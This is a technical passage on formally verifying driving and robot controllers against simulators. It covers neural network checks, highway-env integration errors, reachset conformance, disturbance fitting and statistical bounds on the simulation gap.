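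### Checking a neural network against the rule

The theorem permits a set of actions in each state, and the controller can take any of them. The guarantee also holds for a neural network controller if it outputs a permitted action in every state that satisfies the braking condition. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed this way of connecting a network to a proof in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024).

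The highway networks score three actions (brake, idle and accelerate), and the car performs the one with the highest score. The braking condition always permits braking, so the check looks for states in which the car would idle or accelerate with too little room. The tool NCubeV searches the whole continuous range of states and can list every region of input space that contains violations. If it finds none, the network cannot cause a crash in the model on a trip of any length. The tool does not have to follow the closed loop through time, because the induction already covers that.

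A violation doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. In the example above, a network that accelerates at a gap of 30 metres breaks the rule, but if the front car keeps its speed, the controlled car can brake a second later and stay well clear. It crashes only if the front car brakes hard. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues ran simulations starting from a sample input in each region.

### Differences between the simulator and the specification

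The theorem turned out not to apply to the supplied networks at all. In the specification, "brake" always decelerates a moving car. In the simulator, the target speed that "brake" lowers (the reference speed) has notches at 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 m/s, and a low-level controller adjusts the car's speed towards it. The Farama Foundation's *Control*, a page of the simulator's documentation, gives the resulting acceleration as

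$$a = K_p\,(v_r - v),$$

where $v_r$ is the reference speed, $v$ the current speed and $K_p$ a fixed gain. If the car travels at 10 m/s with a reference of 20, "brake" lowers the reference to 15 and the car speeds up. In a talk in June 2025, Prebet and colleagues gave the opposite case too: "faster" slows the car if its speed is above the new reference.

Even when "brake" does slow the car, the deceleration fades as the speed approaches the reference, whereas the theorem requires at least $b$ until the car stops. Each "brake" decision also lowers the reference by only one notch, so bringing it from 20 m/s to zero takes four decisions. Because the default configuration in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* allows one decision per second, the network makes the last of them three seconds after the first.

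Prebet and colleagues therefore trained new networks with a different setting, also described in the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, in which each action sets the acceleration directly. They warn that this setting is easy to get wrong. It takes a minimum and a maximum, and if a user enters a list of accelerations instead, the software interpolates between the first two. Someone who enters −5, 0 and 5 m/s² to get three actions would get −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car could never accelerate.

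Several other differences made the simulator milder than the model:

- The controlled car always braked at full power, although the specification allows its brakes to deliver less.
- The cars in front followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which its creators designed for studying traffic congestion. These cars rarely brake hard.
- The simulator drew its starting states from a narrow range. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* gives a randomly placed car a speed between 23 and 25 m/s, or between 70% and 80% of the speed limit if the lane has one. It varies the spacing by only 10% either way.

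These differences don't stop the proof from transferring to the simulator, because they only remove behaviour that the model allows. But they weaken any test or training in the simulator, since the dangerous cases the proof covers hardly ever occur there.

The simulator also allowed behavior that the model excludes. Cars in the model never reverse, but the simulator's vehicle code allows speeds down to −40 m/s, and a car that keeps braking after it stops would start rolling backwards. Prebet and colleagues had to loosen the speed limits in one of their safety checks because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the model's range. They had also planned to check whether each simulated step was possible in the model. Early experiments showed that this check would fail in most of the state space, so they kept only the check that the state satisfies the braking condition.

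### The large network

The first new network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, never crashed in 1,000 runs with the simulator's default traffic. NCubeV then took 3.6 hours to examine the network's behaviour with one car in front, and found 14,917 regions where it broke the rule. Simulations started from the sample inputs produced 538 crashes in default traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the front car made an emergency stop, the same method produced 3,593 crashes.

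The 1,000 crash-free runs and the 538 crashes used the same network and default traffic, so the different outcomes came from the starting states. Zero crashes in 1,000 independent runs implies a crash rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for starting states drawn in the same way.

Prebet and colleagues also ran the network 1,000 times in a harsher setting, in which the front car made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its guaranteed braking power. They repeated both tests with two safeguards derived from the proof. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with braking, and a shield makes the network take its highest-scoring permitted action. Every run started from a state that satisfied the braking condition.

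| Setting | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic, crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Default traffic, mean reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop, crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency stop, mean reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The shield didn't reduce the network's reward in default traffic. The experiment doesn't separate two possible causes of the rise from 0% to 99.6%, because the harsher setting changed both the front car's behaviour and the strength of the controlled car's brakes. Neither condition had occurred often enough in training for the network to learn from it.

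### The small network

For a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues changed the training. They drew 80% of the starting states from those that satisfy the braking condition, and in every decision round each of the other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons because NCubeV's running time grows exponentially with network size. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking power at 5 m/s².

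This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car, but it failed the check. After 1.9 hours, NCubeV had found 11,059 regions. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

These counts show that a clean record in a harsher test still left thousands of failures undiscovered. The small network was not necessarily worse than the large one, because its check covered scenes with two to five cars instead of two, and the number of regions depends partly on how the tool divides up the input space.

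None of the network crashes described so far conflicts with the theorem. The theorem guarantees safety only for a car that takes permitted actions, and both networks took forbidden ones.

### Crashes under full braking

Prebet and colleagues then checked whether braking would have prevented each of the small network's crashes. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop from the beginning, which the theorem rules out.

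The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. The Farama Foundation documents equations of motion that, on a straight lane, are the same as those in the proof: position changes at the rate $v$ and speed at the rate $a$. The program approximates this continuous motion in small time steps by the explicit Euler method. In each step of length $\Delta t$ it first moves the car at its old speed and then updates the speed:

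$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + a\,\Delta t.$$

A braking car slows down during the step, so it should cover less ground than $v_k\,\Delta t$. The program moves a car with deceleration $b$ too far by $\tfrac12 b\,\Delta t^2$ each step. The excess adds up to about $\tfrac12 v_0\,\Delta t$ over a complete stop from speed $v_0$, however hard the car brakes.

The car from the replay example travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 45 metres away. Here it brakes at 4.5 m/s², the weakest deceleration its model allows.

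| Steps per second | Stopping distance | Hits an obstacle at 45 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 44.44 m | No |
| 100 | 44.54 m | No |
| 15 (the simulator's default) | 45.11 m | Yes |
| 10 | 45.45 m | Yes |

With steps of 0.1 seconds, the excess is 2.25 centimetres per step, so after 4 seconds the simulated car is 0.9 metres too far along. It reaches the obstacle at 2 m/s. Prebet and colleagues call this an Euler crash. The residual test would detect the error in the first braking step, because the speed changes as the model predicts but the distance does not.

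The same error can hide a crash. If a programmer swapped the two updates, so that the car moved at its new speed, the simulated stopping distance with steps of 0.1 seconds would be 43.45 metres. An obstacle at 44 metres would then appear safe, although in the exact model the car hits it at 2 m/s. The existing order also hides some danger because it underestimates how far an accelerating car travels. A car that accelerates from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² for one second covers 22.5 metres, but a simulation with ten steps gives 22.25 metres.

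### The step-size test

The excess distance is proportional to the step length, so taking ten times as many steps per second reduces it to about a tenth. Prebet and colleagues compared 10 with 100 steps per second. At 100, the crashes under full braking disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. The coarse steps therefore explain the conflict with the theorem but almost none of the network's crashes.

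The repeated run has to leave everything else unchanged. In highway-env, one can raise the simulation rate without changing the controlled car's decision rate, but Bombarda and colleagues found that the simulation rate also determines how often the other cars make decisions. With smaller steps, the front car may react sooner and drive differently, and that alone could prevent the crash. Replaying the front car's recorded accelerations avoids this problem, as does having it brake at a constant rate.

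A hand calculation can sometimes settle whether Euler error caused the crash, without rerunning the simulator. When both cars brake to a standstill, the front car also travels too far, by about $\tfrac12 v_f\,\Delta t$, so the final gap is too small by only $\tfrac12(v_c - v_f)\,\Delta t$. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the error is half a metre, which is too small to have caused the crash if the braking condition held with two metres to spare.

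The Euler crashes show that the monitor and the shield could still allow a crash in the simulator, despite their perfect record. Both rely on braking, and braking from a state that only just satisfies the condition can end in a simulated crash if the time steps are coarse. Their guarantee applies to the model, so the evidence for their safety in the simulator is the 1,000 runs without a crash. Few of the randomly chosen starts in those runs are likely to have had such a thin margin.

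### Deciding which description is right

Prebet and colleagues call the disagreement between their model and highway-env a model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the gap between simulation and reality. They conclude that the simulator in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They assumed throughout the study that the model was correct and the simulator was wrong, but they acknowledge that this is not always the case. They ask whether they should have built a different model in KeYmaera X instead of changing the networks' actions. They justify their choice by citing the written specification, and note that other projects may not have one.

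There is little room to dispute that the simulator is wrong in the Euler crashes. Its results depart from its own documented equations as well as from the model used in the proof, and smaller time steps bring them closer to the documented equations.

The meaning of "brake", by contrast, depends on the car that someone intends to build. If that car accepts only a target speed, as a cruise control does, the simulator describes it better and the theorem is about a different car. A useful proof would then have to include the target speed and the low-level controller, and would probably require larger distances.

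Bombarda and colleagues kept the supplied networks and their target-speed actions, but added an enforcer that commands "slower" whenever the gap falls below the standard safe distance. They verified only that the enforcer always issues this command when it should, so the car may still accelerate after receiving it. The car crashed in 100 of 200 single-lane runs without the enforcer and in none of 600 with it. All 100 crashes involved a network that the organisers had deliberately trained to cause collisions. The front cars in these runs followed the simulator's default traffic model, so the tests contained few of the emergency stops in which a slow or weak response to "slower" would matter most.

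A safety theorem should allow for emergency stops by the front car because real drivers occasionally make them, but a crash rate also depends on how often they happen. The large network's 0% crash rate comes from traffic that hardly ever brakes hard, and its 99.6% rate from a front car that always does, so neither figure estimates how often the network would crash on a real highway. Such an estimate would require data on how often and how hard real drivers brake.

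## Enlarging the disturbance until the model covers the simulator

Sometimes the simulator is accurate and the verified model omits a real effect, such as brake fade. One repair is to enlarge the disturbance set $W$ until the model includes every behavior of the simulator, and then retry the proof. In the braking example, the faded brakes produced 2.0 m/s² less deceleration than nominal, so raising the bound on the braking error from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s² makes the model include the run that crashed.

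The old theorem is false for the enlarged model, which contains a run that starts in $X_0$ and hits the obstacle. No sound tool can certify this model as safe, or any other model that covers a simulator with a genuine crash in it. The larger set is still useful, because new theorems about the enlarged model also hold for the simulator. For example, a car travelling at 16 m/s stops within 42.7 metres even if its brakes deliver only 3 m/s² throughout, so a speed limit of 16 m/s would make the car safe in both.

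The hard part is knowing how large $W$ has to be, since nobody can run a simulator from every start under every disturbance.

### What reachset conformance requires

Let $u$ be a sequence of inputs, and let $Y_k(M, x_0, u)$ be the set of outputs that $M$ can produce at step $k$ from the start $x_0$. The outputs are the quantities one compares, such as position and speed. The model $M$ is reachset-conformant to the simulator $S$ if, for every allowed start, every allowed input sequence and every step,

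$$Y_k(S, x_0, u) \subseteq Y_k(M, x_0, u).$$

A safety proof for $M$ then also holds for $S$, because any unsafe output that $S$ could produce at step $k$ would also lie in $Y_k(M, x_0, u)$, and the proof shows that this set contains no unsafe outputs. Tang and Althoff note that the condition is also necessary. If $S$ can produce an output at step $k$ that $M$ cannot, then the safety claim "this output never occurs at step $k$" is true of $M$ but false of $S$.

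*Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) formally defines reachset conformance, including for models that switch between modes, such as a robot that is or isn't touching a surface. The condition is deliberately weak, and claims about the order of events need a stronger one. In the pendulum example, the record "$a$, then $-a$" stays inside the reachable sets but violates the claim that the angle never changes sign, even though that claim is true of the model. According to Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, such claims carry over from the model if it can reproduce every whole sequence of outputs, and claims about internal states carry over if it can reproduce states and outputs together.

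For most simulators, nobody can compute $Y_k(S, x_0, u)$. The practical version of the condition therefore replaces it with recorded runs. Each test case $m$ has a start, an input sequence and recorded outputs $y_k^{(m)}$, and the model passes if

$$y_k^{(m)} \in Y_k\big(M, x_0^{(m)}, u^{(m)}\big) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and } k.$$

The reachability tool CORA includes functions for this check, which Althoff (2023) describes in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*. Passing the check establishes containment only for the recorded runs, and extending the result to other runs requires a further argument.

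### Fitting the size of the disturbance

A huge disturbance set would contain every record, but the model could then do almost anything and no proof would succeed. The aim is therefore to find the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain the data:

$$\min_{M}\ \sum_{m}\sum_{k} \operatorname{size}\Big(Y_k\big(M, x_0^{(m)}, u^{(m)}\big)\Big) \quad \text{subject to containing every } y_k^{(m)}.$$

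This problem is intractable to solve exactly, so Lützow, Urbano and colleagues break it into steps. They start with a deterministic model, either from physics or from a standard fit to separate data, and insert uncertain quantities wherever it could be wrong. An error in a coefficient has more effect when the signal it multiplies is large, whereas an error added to the next state has the same effect everywhere. They recommend including some additive errors, whose effect on the reachable sets is broad and easy to interpret. Finally, they compute how large each uncertain quantity has to be.

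*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) shows that, for linear models, that last step is a linear program. Every output of a linear model is the undisturbed output plus a weighted sum of past disturbances. If each disturbance ranges over $[-\alpha, \alpha]$, doubling $\alpha$ doubles the width that the disturbances add to the reachable set. Both the size of the sets and the containment conditions are therefore linear in $\alpha$.

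The braking example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the record contains the car's speed every half second, and $\alpha$ is the unknown bound on the braking error. An error of $\alpha$ changes the speed by $0.5\,\alpha$ in each half second. The simulated car matches the undisturbed model for two seconds, and then the gap between its speed and the model's grows by 1 m/s every half second, with the simulated car going faster.

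| Time | Simulated speed above the undisturbed model | Largest excess that the model allows | Smallest $\alpha$ that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1 m/s | $2.5\,\alpha$ | 0.40 m/s² |
| 3.0 s | 2 m/s | $3.0\,\alpha$ | 0.67 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | 3 m/s | $3.5\,\alpha$ | 0.86 m/s² |
| 4.0 s | 4 m/s | $4.0\,\alpha$ | 1.00 m/s² |

The fit returns 1.0 m/s², half the actual error of 2.0 m/s², because the model can reach each recorded speed by braking weakly from the start. If the model had to reproduce the whole run, the fit would return 2.0 m/s².

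A fitted bound is therefore the smallest number that makes the sets wide enough for these records over this length of time, not an estimate of the physical error. If another run starts with brakes that are already hot, the error is 2.0 m/s² from the outset, and the model with a bound of 1.0 fails to contain the run after half a second.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* extends the method to nonlinear models and to cases where the engineer knows less in advance. If the equations and their parameters are known, the program fits only the disturbance sets. It can also fit the parameters, or build the whole model from data.

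Any approximation in the fit must make the computed sets smaller than the true ones, rather than larger as in the proof, so that an output inside a computed set is certainly inside the true one. Tang and Althoff obtain slightly smaller sets by holding the disturbance constant within each time step. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fit nonlinear models through a linear approximation, which can make the sets too large or too small, so the recorded runs are worth checking again against the sets used in the proof.

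### A 6-variable car and a 28-variable car

Before any of these programs existed, Althoff and Dolan (2012) enlarged a disturbance set by trial and error in *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*. They wanted a self-driving car to verify each planned manoeuvre while driving, by computing every part of the road it might occupy and checking for overlap with other vehicles. Each plan ended with braking to a safe stop, so the car always had a verified plan to fall back on if the next check came too late. The model had to be simple enough to analyse faster than real time.

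The verified model is a bicycle model, which merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into one. Its six variables are the car's position (two numbers), speed, heading, rate of turning and slip angle (the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves). The friction coefficient between tyres and road can take any value from 0.8 to 1, a range that represents a dry road.

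The detailed simulator has 28 variables and uses the parameters of a BMW 320i. It models roll, pitch, the suspension, and the spin and slip of each wheel, with a nonlinear tyre model that is common in industry. It still omits some effects, such as flexing in the steering system. The same controller steered both cars along the planned path, using measurements with errors of up to 8 centimetres in each position coordinate, 0.2 degrees in heading and 0.08 m/s in speed.

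No tool could compute the reachable set of the 28-variable car. Althoff and Dolan therefore searched for single states of that car outside the reachable set of the bicycle model. They used a rapidly-exploring random tree, a method from robot motion planning that spreads simulated states widely. At each time step, the search repeated the following procedure for a fixed number of samples:

1. Pick a target point in a box around the planned path, first from the corners of the box and later at random.
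2. Among the simulated states at this time, find the one closest to the target once projected onto the six variables.
3. From that state, simulate the next step under each of 64 extreme inputs. These are all the combinations of lowest and highest values for the five sensor errors and the friction coefficient ($2^6 = 64$).
4. Keep the result that lands closest to the target.

Whenever a simulated state left the reachable interval of some variable, they enlarged the disturbance on that variable and recomputed the reachable set. They stopped when every state in all three test manoeuvres lay inside the reachable intervals. The manoeuvres were an evasive lane change with braking, a double lane change (the moose test), and a corner with braking followed by acceleration. The car started at about 15 m/s and reached accelerations of up to 8 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres.

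The bicycle model needed only one added disturbance, an error between −1 and 0 m/s² in its forward acceleration. This error accounts for the tyre drag that slows a car when it slides partly sideways, which the model omits. It is never positive because drag can't speed the car up. Althoff and Dolan also enlarged the set of starting states by 5% in each direction.

Feedback helped to limit the effect of this correction. The controller commands an extra 10 m/s² of acceleration for every 1 m/s the car is below its target speed, so a constant drag of 1 m/s² slows the car by only about 0.1 m/s before the controller balances it. Without feedback, the same drag would slow the car by 5.5 m/s over the moose test.

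Althoff and Dolan repeated the analysis with the model's friction coefficient fixed at 0.9, while the simulated car's friction still varied. The bicycle model then needed a second disturbance, an error of up to 0.15 radians per second either way in the rate at which the slip angle changes. Fixing the friction made the reachable sets slightly tighter and much faster to compute:

| Manoeuvre | Duration | Reachable set, friction fixed | Reachable set, friction uncertain | One run of the 28-variable car |
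|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive lane change | 2.43 s | 1.30 s | 3.97 s | 3.40 s |
| Moose test | 5.48 s | 2.97 s | 8.93 s | 7.14 s |
| Cornering | 2.80 s | 1.53 s | 4.86 s | 4.18 s |

With friction fixed at 0.9, enclosing every behaviour of the small model took less than half as long as a single run of the large one. It took little more than half as long as the manoeuvre itself, so the car could verify a plan before driving it. But fixing friction makes the result less certain, because coverage of other values then depends on the search having found the worst cases. If friction is instead an uncertain parameter, the reachability computation itself covers every value from 0.8 to 1.

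### What the search for escapes leaves open

Althoff and Dolan assume that the bicycle model contains all behaviour of the 28-variable car model if intensive testing finds no behaviour outside it. The proof about the bicycle model is mathematical, but applying it to the simulator depends on this testing, which is another failure search.

This search is still more informative than a search for crashes, because it tests containment at every step, even in runs that end safely. A mismatch that would cause a crash in one run in a million might cause an escape in one run in a hundred.

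The search could still have missed some states because it tried only extreme inputs. A car's dynamics are nonlinear, so an intermediate input might produce a more extreme state. To save time, Althoff and Dolan also compared the simulated states with boxes drawn around the reachable sets. A state can lie inside the box but outside the set, so a collision check that uses the tighter set could miss it. The three manoeuvres all started at the same speed on dry roads, and a wet road or a start at 30 m/s might require a larger disturbance.

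Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, later used quite different bounds for a real car. They compared the reachable set with 27 double lane changes by a Cadillac SRX, 14 of them over potholes and loose tarmac. They set the forward disturbance to zero and allowed errors of 0.2 radians per second in the rate of slip and 0.2 radians per second squared in the turning acceleration. The car drove at a constant 7.5 m/s with a sideways acceleration of at most 2 m/s², far gentler than the simulated manoeuvres. They expected more variation in other places and weather, and left bounds validated by extensive driving to future work. For position and heading, they used sensor bounds that contain 99.7% of readings if the noise is normally distributed, so about one reading in 370 would fall outside them.

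In *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, Schürmann, Heß and colleagues fitted one small model to both a simulator and a real vehicle. The model has four variables (position, heading and speed), while the simulator has 29. They ran 480 simulations at speeds of 10 to 25 m/s and sideways accelerations of up to 4 m/s², and recorded five drives in a real automated car. They then enlarged the errors allowed in the model until it could reproduce every recorded run from beginning to end, which is a stricter test than covering each recorded state separately.

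| | Position error | Heading error | Speed error | Acceleration disturbance | Steering disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors put into the simulations | 0.015 m | 0.15° | 0.05 m/s | 0.025 m/s² | 0.2° |
| Fitted to 480 simulations | 0.025 m | 0.25° | 0.075 m/s | 0.1 m/s² | 0.5° |
| Fitted to 5 real drives | 0.025 m | 0.3° | 0.075 m/s | 0.03 m/s² | 0.5° |

The simulated car already had random steering errors of up to 0.2 degrees, so most of the fitted 0.5 degrees probably comes from the simplicity of the small model. The steering error needed to make the small model cover the simulator grew with speed and sideways acceleration. The real drives also gave 0.5 degrees, but all five repeated the same lane change at 10 m/s, so they don't show whether the simulator is accurate at 25 m/s, where the small model fits it worst.

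For robots that press against a surface, what the model covers also depends on the tested range. Tang and Althoff fitted a model to ten recordings, five at a contact speed of 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model contained all measurements at three speeds in between, but not at 0.25 m/s, where the force of the impact tilted the robot's mounting. After they added one recording at 0.25 m/s, the model contained the others at that speed. Adding a recording of a failure to the data can therefore improve the model a great deal.

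When the target has a known formula, a tool can try to prove that the model covers it. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) replaced a neural controller for a taxiing aircraft with simple linear formulas, one for each of 16,384 cells of the state space. They estimated an error bound for each formula from samples, then used neural network verifiers to check it. The verifiers timed out or failed on about 80% of the cells. They confirmed most of the rest, but found a few where the network's output went about 5% beyond the allowed range. The researchers then widened all the bounds by 10%, which reduced the provably safe share of the state space from 84% to 83%. The wider bounds are more plausible, but for the undecided cells they still depend on sampling.

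### How often a new run will escape

Random test cases can at least bound the probability of an escape. Suppose someone fits $d$ bounds to $n$ recorded runs with the linear program. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues show that the expected probability that a new run stays inside the reachable sets at every step is at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}.$$

The reason is that only a few runs determine the fitted model. If a model with $d$ unknown bounds is fitted to all $n+1$ runs, including the new one, there are at most $d$ runs whose individual removal would change the solution. The new run can fall outside a model fitted to the other $n$ only if it is one of those $d$. If it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ runs, the probability of that is at most $d/(n+1)$.

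With six unknown bounds, an expected coverage of 99% requires 599 runs, and 99.9% requires 5,999. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many variables the simulator has, so the method works for very detailed simulators if they run fast enough.

The formula assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Runs drawn independently from the same distribution satisfy this, but runs from a failure search do not. Adaptive stress testing chooses disturbances to cause failures, so it may find an escape quickly even if only one ordinary run in a thousand escapes. The coverage given by the formula is also an average over possible data sets, so an unlucky set of recordings can produce a model with lower coverage.

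A random tree explores unlikely places that random runs rarely reach, but unlike those runs, it gives no probability.

### Joining separately fitted parts

A complete simulator may contain a tyre model, a brake model and a sensor model from different teams. Fitting a single disturbance set to the complete simulator requires running all of it, and replacing any part means fitting the set again. If a system has four parts with three versions each, there are 81 complete systems to analyse but only 12 part versions.

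Lützow, Urbano and colleagues proved that if each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, joining those models gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole system. This holds for parts connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and so for any architecture built from these connections. If a connection itself distorts the signal, the model needs to include a bound on the distortion.

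For parts in series, the proof takes the parts in signal order. The first model's output set contains every real output of the first part, so the second model receives every input that the second part could receive, and perhaps more. Extra inputs can only enlarge the second model's output set, so it still contains every real output of the second part. For a feedback loop, the same argument applies one time step after another. It requires each input to depend only on outputs from earlier steps, so that the sets at one step are complete before the next begins.

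The result matters for closed-loop proofs because the controller is usually known exactly and only the plant needs fitting. But the proof lets the signal between two parts take any value in its reachable set at each step, whatever its value was before. An analyst who computes the joined sets by simply linking the two parts' equations may get smaller sets, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

The pendulum model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a second component outputs the change in the pendulum's angle from one step to the next. In the linked equations, the angle stays at $a$ or $-a$ after the first step, so the output at the second step is always zero. A real pendulum that swings from $a$ to $-a$ gives an output of $-2a$, so the linked model is not reachset-conformant even though the pendulum model was. A feedback controller can cause the same problem, because its commands depend on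 the whole sequence of outputs. Fitting the plant model to reproduce whole runs avoids the problem. So does fitting the closed loop as a single model, as Althoff and Dolan did.

The statistical guarantee also applies to the joined model. If the joined model misses a run, at least one of its parts missed it, so its probability of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities. With $n$ test cases for each part, the formula stays the same and $d$ becomes the total number of fitted bounds. Each part's test cases must resemble the signals it receives inside the complete system. If the controller changes, the plant may receive commands that its old test cases never included.

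### The brake test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the method to a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit follows a commanded pressure after a 0.14-second delay, and the brake pads then produce a torque that depends on the pressure and friction. They recorded eight 1.5-second braking tests, all from 100 km/h with the same pressure command. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the disk was dry, wet or corroded.

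No single deterministic model fitted all these conditions well. A model fitted jointly to six of the tests had a mean squared pressure error 8 to 17 times as large as that of models fitted to each test separately. Fitting a separate model to every combination of conditions would have required 96 models, and more if the hardware changed.

They then added six uncertain quantities to the joint model and fitted their sizes to the same six tests. Three came out as zero. The other three were errors of 1.30 in the gain from command to pressure (nominally 2.66), 0.63 in the pressure reading and 0.27 in the torque reading. The resulting reachable sets also contained the two tests left out of the fit.

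That is encouraging, but two new tests are weak evidence, and with six bounds and six tests the formula guarantees an expected coverage of only one seventh. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need many more tests, with varied commands. Every test here used the same command, so the guarantee does not apply to a controller that changes the pressure from moment to moment.

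Next, they doubled a gain in the software that controls the pressure and recorded one more test. Pressure now built up faster, and the run left the old model's reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To update the model, they required the new disturbance set to contain both the new run and the old set shrunk by a factor $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ keeps all the old uncertainty, and setting $\lambda = 0$ discards the old data. They chose 0.99, because one new run is too little data to replace six old ones. The error in the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the error in the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73. The same update would suit a simulator with a new version of one component. Without new runs, an engineer can enlarge the set by judgement, but then has no statistical guarantee.

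To test joining parts, they treated the hydraulic unit as a black box. They trained a small neural network to predict its pressure, added 18 uncertain quantities and fitted their sizes, only two of which were nonzero. They separately fitted a friction model with three uncertain quantities, then connected the two models. Linking the equations is harmless here because the torque at each moment depends only on the current pressure and friction, not on earlier pressures.

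The joined model contained the recorded torques without further fitting. Its reachable sets were wider than those of the earlier model, which used knowledge of the hydraulics and fitted pressure and friction together. However, fitting the two parts had used all eight tests, so the combination was not tested on an unseen run. With 21 fitted bounds and eight tests, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no coverage. An expected coverage of 99% would take 2,099 tests, which is a lot for a test bench but may be feasible in a simulator.

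## Error bounds estimated from simulator samples

A recorded run shows the error only in the states it visits, but most simulators can start from any state the user chooses. The user can therefore pick a state $x$ and a command $u$, advance the simulator and the verified model by one step, and measure the size of the residual, $e(x,u)$. A bound on $e$ that holds throughout a region can serve as the disturbance set, and every simulator run that stays in the region is then a run of $M$. But the user can measure $e$ at only finitely many points.

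### Assuming that the error changes slowly

A Lipschitz constant of the error is a number $L$ such that the errors at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. If every point of the region lies within a distance $r$ of some sample, and the largest error at the samples is $e_{\max}$, then everywhere in the region

$$e(x,u) \le e_{\max} + L\,r.$$

If the largest observed error is 0.03, the error's Lipschitz constant is 0.5 and every point is within 0.1 of a sample, the bound is $0.03 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.08$.

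The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of variables. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, covering the box $[-1,1]^5$ this way takes 10 samples along each axis, or 100,000 in all. With straight-line distance, a square grid needs 23 per axis, or over 6 million in all. Commands also count as dimensions if they vary continuously.

The Lipschitz constant is harder to obtain than the samples. It is usually larger than the steepest slope between any two samples, and never smaller, so error bounds that use this slope as an estimate can be too small. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects the estimate for measurement noise and shows that, given enough data, it comes close to the true constant with high probability. In *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*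 (2025), the estimate reaches the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Convergence can also be slow. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimates a related constant for noisy systems, which describes how fast the probabilities of the next states change with the current state. The error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ state variables. With five variables, halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

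Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, add a safety margin to the estimated Lipschitz constant. They draw many batches of sample pairs, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution to these maxima. If the fitted distribution has a finite upper limit, they take that limit as their estimate of the constant and use the top of its confidence interval as the bound. The probability that this bound is at least as large as the true constant, 97.5% in their experiments, is exact only as the batches become infinitely large.

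### Drawing the samples at random

A second kind of bound needs no Lipschitz constant. Draw $N$ independent pairs of state and command from some distribution $\pi$, and let $e_{\max}$ again be the largest error. Now consider the worst share $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$, meaning the pairs with the largest errors. If at least one sample falls in that share, then $e_{\max}$ is at least as large as every error outside it. All $N$ samples miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So if

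$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta,$$

then with confidence $1-\beta$, a new draw from $\pi$ exceeds $e_{\max}$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this takes 1,375 samples, however many variables the simulator has.

The price is that the remaining 1% of $\pi$ can have errors of any size.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used this argument with real robots in place of a detailed simulator. The robots were a small wheeled one in the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged walking one. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns. For each sample, they sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its movement with the model's prediction.

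For the Robotarium, the largest error in 600 samples was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. The formula guarantees with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of errors are below this value, and a larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with this. For the walking robot, 100 samples give a bound on at least 97% of errors at the same confidence.

They then simulated the unicycle with a random error of up to this size at every step, and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of random obstacle courses, again with 95% confidence. On the real machines, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 walking runs reported. Taken alone, and at the same confidence, the 40 successes imply a success rate above about 93%, while the 10 successes imply only a rate above about 74%.

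The simulated test is less demanding than a reachability proof with the same error bound. The test's errors are independent and in random directions, so they mostly cancel, and over 50 steps they add up to about seven times the typical error. A steady error in one direction, which a misaligned wheel might cause, adds up to 50 times the typical error. The proof has to allow for a steady error, but the test almost never produces one.

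### Simulation gap functions

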